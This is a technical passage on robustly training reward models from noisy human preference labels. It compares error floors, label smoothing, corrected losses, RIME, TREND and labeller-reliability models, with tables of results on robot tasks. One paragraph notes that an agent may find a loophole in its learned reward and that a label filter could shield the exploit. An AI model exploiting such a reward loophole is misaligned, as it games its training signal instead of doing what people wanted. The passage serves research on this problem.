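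Hong and colleagues' experiments support the hopeful result for demonstrations. They simulated people who underestimate chance, overvalue immediate rewards or are still learning the task. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft on a pad. In every case, the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the actual behaviour, and there was no sign of a small mismatch causing a disastrous error. The analysis assumes that the data determine a single best reward. It measures errors in the reward's parameters, and even small errors in these can lead to bad behaviour in some environments.

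A wrong assumption about how people err can distort the learned reward more than the errors themselves. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), algorithms that knew the type of irrationality inferred rewards much better than algorithms that assumed people were noisily rational. One simulated person planned only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward and missed a better one farther away. An algorithm that assumed the person had planned further ahead inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. The same problem arises for comparisons under the regret model, in which people judge a clip by where it leads. A reward model that assumes they only add up the rewards within the clip will learn the wrong rewards from their labels.

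Even correct labels can lead to a wrong reward if the agent attaches them to the wrong states. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers an agent that cannot observe the full state of its environment and has to estimate it from an imperfect model. The paper's bound on the reward error has one term for the limited number of comparisons and another for errors in the estimated state. More comparisons reduce the first term, but the second shrinks only if the agent estimates the state more accurately.

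## Training a reward model that tolerates wrong labels

The simplest remedies for wrong labels change one line of the loss, while the most demanding need several reward models, demonstrations or a record of who gave each answer. Every remedy assumes something about which labels are wrong, and if that assumption is false, the remedy can do more harm than the wrong labels.

### The error floor

Christiano and colleagues assume that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers pick the wrong segment, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The predicted probability of a preference becomes

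P′ = 0.05 + 0.9P,

which stays between 5% and 95% however large the reward gap.

Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of 6 and the labeller picks the other segment. The floor raises the predicted probability of that answer from 0.0025 to 0.052 and lowers the loss from 6.00 to 2.95. It reduces the gradient that narrows the gap even more, from 1.00 to 0.04, because a slip is now by far the most likely explanation for the answer. With the floor, a contradicting label has the most influence when the predicted gap is about 1.5.

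The floor works best when it matches the rate at which labellers actually flip their answers. If they flip 10%, a true gap of 4 is fitted as 2.56, compared with 2.05 under the standard loss. If they never flip an answer, a true gap of 2 is fitted as about 2.5. At a true gap of 4, labellers who never flip choose the higher-reward trajectory 98% of the time, which is more often than the floor allows, so the fitted gap grows until something else limits it. Labellers' answers to the obvious pairs in an audit give an estimate of the right rate.

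### Held-out labels and averaging

Christiano and colleagues hold out about 37% of the comparisons to test each of their three reward models. They adjust the penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. When a network memorises wrong labels, its training loss falls but its held-out loss does not, so the ratio rises and they increase the penalty.

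This works for random errors because a network cannot predict them on new pairs. But if people consistently misjudge one posture, the same mistake appears in both sets of labels, and a model that has learned it still passes the test.

Averaging reward models reduces the effect of wrong labels that individual models memorise. Each model's random resample omits any given comparison 37% of the time, so three models all train on a particular wrong label only about a quarter of the time. But averaging is not enough at high error rates. In the experiments for *RIME*, PEBBLE averaged three reward models, and its success rate at pressing a button still fell from 93% when 10% of labels were flipped to 22% when 20% were flipped.

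### Label smoothing and its opposite

Label smoothing replaces labels of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues found it ineffective against wrong labels. This is because flipped labels already move the average label towards one half, so minimising the loss gives a smaller reward gap between the two trajectories, and smoothing shrinks that gap further.

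A correction has to move the labels the other way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one for direct preference optimisation, which also works for a reward model:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε).

With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, this loss has the same gradient as the standard loss with labels of 1.125 and −0.125. The table compares these losses when the true gap is 4 and labellers flip 10% of their answers.

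| Loss | Fitted gap, with many labels | Slope from one wrong label at a predicted gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Label smoothing (0.95 and 0.05) | 1.71 | 0.95 |
| Error floor of 5% | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| Error floor of 10% | 4.00 | 0.02 |
| Corrected loss | 4.00 | 1.12 |

The corrected loss and the 10% floor both recover the true gap if each pair has many labels. Most pairs in robot experiments have only one label, and for those pairs the corrected loss gives a wrong label slightly more influence than the standard loss does, so the floor is safer.

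*RIME* compares several remedies added to PEBBLE, with 30% of labels flipped. The figures are returns for the walking tasks and success rates in percent for the arm tasks.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28 | 4 |
| Absolute error as the loss | 453 | 246 | 71 | 18 |
| Cross-entropy capped at 2.08 | 548 | 234 | 36 | 20 |
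| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74 | 38 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80 | 59 |

The two bounded losses limit the influence of labels that contradict the reward model, much as the error floor does, and they generally helped. Dropping high-loss labels worked better, but the researchers let the method drop up to 30% of labels, exactly the share that were wrong, which nobody knows in advance in practice. The Quadruped column also overstates the gains over PEBBLE, because PEBBLE's score of 125 matches its result with 2,000 labels elsewhere in the paper, while RIME's 301 matches its result with 4,000. PEBBLE scored 165 with 4,000 labels.

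### How RIME sorts the labels

RIME relies on wrong labels having a high loss until the network memorises them. Each time RIME updates the reward model, it sorts all the labels collected so far:

1. If a label's loss is below a lower threshold, RIME trains on it.
2. If the loss is above an upper threshold of about 6.9, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. At this loss, the reward model gives the label less than one chance in a thousand.
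3. If the loss is in between, RIME leaves the label out of this update. The label can return later.

The lower threshold is derived by assuming that no correct label has a loss above ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The opposite answer has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so a wrong label has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). With ρ = 0.1, wrong labels have losses of at least 2.35 and are easy to separate from correct ones. Once ρ exceeds 0.69, the two ranges can overlap. A correct label has a loss of about 0.69 when the model rates the two clips equally, so the argument suits obvious pairs much better than close ones.

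In practice, RIME uses

lower threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs,

where ρ is the highest loss among the labels in the last update and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The weight β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so RIME keeps more doubtful labels early on. On Walker the threshold settled at 0.97, and on the button task at 0.71. These losses correspond to predicted probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49. By the end, RIME was training almost entirely on labels that the reward model already agreed with, or on labels it had reversed.

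### The warm start

Such a filter needs a reasonable reward model from the beginning. Otherwise it discards correct labels, and the reward model's mistakes compound. PEBBLE first trains the agent to explore, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, then switches to a reward model that starts from random weights. The agent loses some of its skill in the switch. RIME makes the switch smoother by first training the reward model to predict the exploration reward. The exploration reward contains no information about the task, but for walking, a reward model that values varied movement is probably a better starting point than one with random weights.

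The filter and the warm start depend on each other. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, PEBBLE's return was 431. It rose to 457 with the filter alone, 483 with the warm start alone and 741 with both. With 10% flipped, the filter alone did slightly worse than PEBBLE (688 against 749). On the button task, which had many more labels, the filter alone produced most of the improvement.

### Results by error rate

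The next table keeps the number of labels fixed as the error rate rises.

| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button, 10,000 | RIME | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |
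| | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |

RIME helped most when 20% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, it lost its advantage on Quadruped and Hammer, although doubling the number of labels raised its Quadruped return to 301 and its success on the button task to 80%. It failed on Walker at 45% and on Cheetah at 40%, even with ten times as many labels. In a separate test with a scripted oracle's perfect labels, RIME did at least as well as PEBBLE on all four tasks, so the filter did no visible harm there.

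The paper also tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. They compared clips of the one-legged Hopper and were told only that it should learn to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels to RIME and 100 to PEBBLE, with the clips shuffled so that nobody knew which agent they were judging. RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE and learned to do several backflips in a row.

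Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a hand-written backflip reward, but these were probably not random errors. If every answer had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, 100 answers would contain about 3 bits of information, as much as three error-free answers. That seems far too little to teach a backflip. The students more likely erred on close pairs, or judged backflips by a different standard from the hand-written reward. The test is therefore encouraging about using RIME with real people, but it doesn't show that RIME can handle 40% random errors.

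### Reward models that check one another

A reward model that filters its own training labels can reinforce its own errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that filter labels for one another. In each batch, the first model picks the 60% of labels on which its loss is lowest and passes them to the second to train on. The second does the same for the third, and the third for the first. Because the models start from different weights and see the data in different orders, they are less likely to memorise the same wrong labels.

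With 40% of labels flipped on a hammering task, about 80% of the labels that passed TREND's filter were correct. Out of every 100 labels, the filter kept about 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Agents also did better with TREND than when each model chose its own labels.

Much of TREND's success comes from demonstrations, however. On the button task with 40% of the labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely, and TREND's three reward models reached about 40% success without demonstrations. Adding a single expert demonstration raised this to about 90%. The agent imitates the demonstration before it receives any labels and keeps training on it afterwards, so part of what it learns does not depend on the labels.

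Huang and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older vision-language model that mislabeled 36% of pairs on a drawer task. The success rate on that task was about 20% with RL-VLM-F, 40% with RL-VLM-F and a demonstration, and 90% with TREND. On the hammer and button tasks, up to half of the model's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

### Estimating each labeller's reliability

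If the data record who gave each answer, an algorithm can give less weight to careless people's answers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their algorithm starts with a guess at each person's error rates and uses it to estimate the probable correct answer to each question. It then compares everyone's answers with those estimates to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

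*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does something similar for language models. It estimates how often each annotator gives each possible answer when the true answer is the first option, the second option or a tie. This distinguishes annotators who declare too many ties from those who guess.

These methods learn most when several people answer the same question. If each pair has only one label, labellers can be compared only through the estimated rewards. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward gap by each labeller's reliability, which runs from 1 (reliable) to −1 (adversarial). Their algorithm estimates rewards and reliabilities together, without test questions with known answers. It was more robust than the methods they compared it with, even when many labellers guessed. However, it ranks a fixed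 set of items and does not train an agent.

Crowd-BT, an earlier model that Shejole and colleagues describe, instead gives each person their own flip rate. This suits people who err like *B-Pref*'s Mistake labeller, whereas the multiplier suits those who err mostly on close pairs, as its Stoc labeller does. Shejole and colleagues also describe FactorBT, which adds an estimate of how much each person's answers depend on irrelevant features, such as which side of the screen an item is on. FactorBT would suit a vision-language model that favours the second image.

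*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* applies the multiplier to reinforcement learning, so that the labellers share one reward network and can each label different pairs. A labeller's weight rises if their answers match the predicted rewards, drifts towards zero if they guess, and becomes negative if they consistently contradict the predictions. The negative weight reverses their answers, which makes them useful. Deliberate saboteurs may be rare, but a person who misread the question as "which is worse?" would also give reversed answers.

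We cannot tell from the labels alone which group of labellers is right, because reversing the reward and every labeller's weight leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The method therefore starts with a reward of zero and equal weights, so that the majority determines the direction of the first step. In 200 simulations with three reliable labellers and one adversary, it found the correct direction every time, while a version that started with large random rewards did so 36% of the time. With one reliable labeller and three adversaries, the method always went in the wrong direction when it started from zero. When the researchers trained agents on labels from scripted experts, most of them reliable, the method also outperformed PEBBLE, and it outperformed RIME when one of the experts was an adversary.

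Measuring reliability by agreement with the majority is risky when labellers want different things. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a fast walk and 40% prefer a steady one, and this preference decides how they label most pairs. The algorithm could give the second group a negative weight and count their votes for steadiness as votes for speed.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address conflicting preferences by training several reward networks and combining them with weights that depend on the trajectory. They report better predictions and more reliable agents than with single reward models. The combined model can apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, but it gives each trajectory only one reward, so it cannot represent both preferences when two people disagree about the same pair.

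### Errors that depend on what the clips show

RIME's main tests flip labels at random. Li and colleagues tested it with errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs. These included the similar clips and uncertain pairs described earlier, pairs with very different joint forces, and uncertain pairs that also had either similar clips or very different joint forces. RIME was the only noise-robust method they tested, because TREND's code was not available. They compared it with PEBBLE and two PEBBLE variants, RUNE and SURF.

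They conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME, a noise-robust method, in most settings. RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if the four were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah figure counts against RIME.

Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME looks better. Across seven kinds of clip-dependent error at four error rates, its average return was higher in 24 of 28 settings on Quadruped, 20 on Walker and 10 on Cheetah. On three robot-arm tasks, it was higher in 39 of 48 settings. Each average covers only five runs, and many differences are small. SURF often did worst of the four methods. It labels additional pairs with its own reward model, which probably spreads that model's mistakes.

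RIME performed well despite errors on pairs that differed in force, or in gripper movement on the arm tasks. Under Li and colleagues' definition of these errors, however, a flip is more likely when the first clip has the larger value than when the second does. If the clips appear in random order, the errors partly cancel, so this is a mild test.

The results for Cheetah show where the filter breaks down.

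| Where the wrong labels fall | RIME, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | RIME, 40% wrong | PEBBLE, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 635 | 309 | 234 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 435 | 270 | 231 |
| Uncertain pairs | 550 | 673 | 2 | 188 |
| Pairs that are both | 562 | 672 | 0 | 280 |

On an uncertain pair, the predicted probability is close to one half, so a correct label and a wrong one both have a loss of about 0.69. RIME cannot distinguish them, so it keeps both. If most labels on such pairs are wrong, the reward model moves towards the wrong labels, and RIME starts to treat correct labels on similar pairs as mistakes. PEBBLE learns from the same wrong labels, but it keeps the correct ones that contradict them.

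### How a filter can make errors worse

Systematic errors cause the same problem. In the earlier example, viewers mistook a dangerous forward lean for speed, and 65% of labels favoured the leaning robot. A reward model that fits these labels gives the wrong labels a loss of 0.43 and the correct ones a loss of 1.05. At RIME's final threshold for Walker, 0.97, the filter would keep the wrong labels and discard the 35% that were correct. The remaining labels would all favour leaning, so the predicted gap would grow. Once it passed 6.9, RIME would start to reverse the correct labels, so that they favoured leaning too.

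The filter can also discard correct labels about rare events. Suppose the faster robot is better in nearly every pair, but in a few pairs it is about to fall and people rightly choose the slower one. If the reward model predicts a 95% chance that the faster robot is preferred, those labels have a loss of 3.0 and the filter discards them, even though they may be the only evidence in the data that falling is bad.

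The same could happen when an agent finds a loophole in its reward. The reward model rates the exploit highly, so the new labels that would normally close the loophole have some of the highest losses in the data. RIME's extra tolerance for doubtful labels is also smaller late in training, when an agent is more likely to have found a loophole. None of these papers measured which correct labels the filters removed.

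Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of where people err instead. When errors fell mostly on similar clips and the researchers knew the error rate, training only on the least similar pairs consistently beat RIME on Walker. When they didn't know the rate, keeping only the least similar half still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. But this filtering also removes comparisons from which the reward model could learn fine distinctions, as happened when Metcalf and colleagues kept only high-agreement pairs.

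### Choosing a remedy

An audit can show which kind of error a dataset contains. The error floor, held-out labels and averaging require little enough extra data and compute to be practical in most cases.

| What the audit shows | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a few obvious pairs wrong | An error floor set to the measured slip rate | Too high a floor exaggerates large gaps |
| Most errors are on close pairs | The standard loss, which already expects them, with longer clips if possible | A filter may remove the labels that teach fine distinctions |
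| 20–35% of labels are wrong, with no pattern | RIME or TREND, more labels, and a demonstration if one is available | The filter may fail if the errors do have a pattern |
| Some labellers are much less accurate than others | A separate reliability for each labeller | The method needs a reliable majority |
| Labellers favour one side of the screen | Random order, or a model that includes the side | Random order removes the bias but not the noise |
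| People are consistent but disagree with each other | Ranked priorities in the instructions, or a separate reward model for each group | A reliability model may override the minority |
| People agree with each other but misjudge the same feature | Better instructions or a different view, then new labels for the affected pairs | More labels of the old kind, or a filter, may entrench the mistake |

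Before relying on a filter, researchers can ask people to compare 50 of the discarded pairs again, which takes three or four minutes. If the filter is removing accidental errors, most of the new answers should contradict the old ones. If most match the old answers, the filter is discarding real judgements. Someone who knows the task well should then check those judgements, because ordinary labellers would repeat a mistake they all share.
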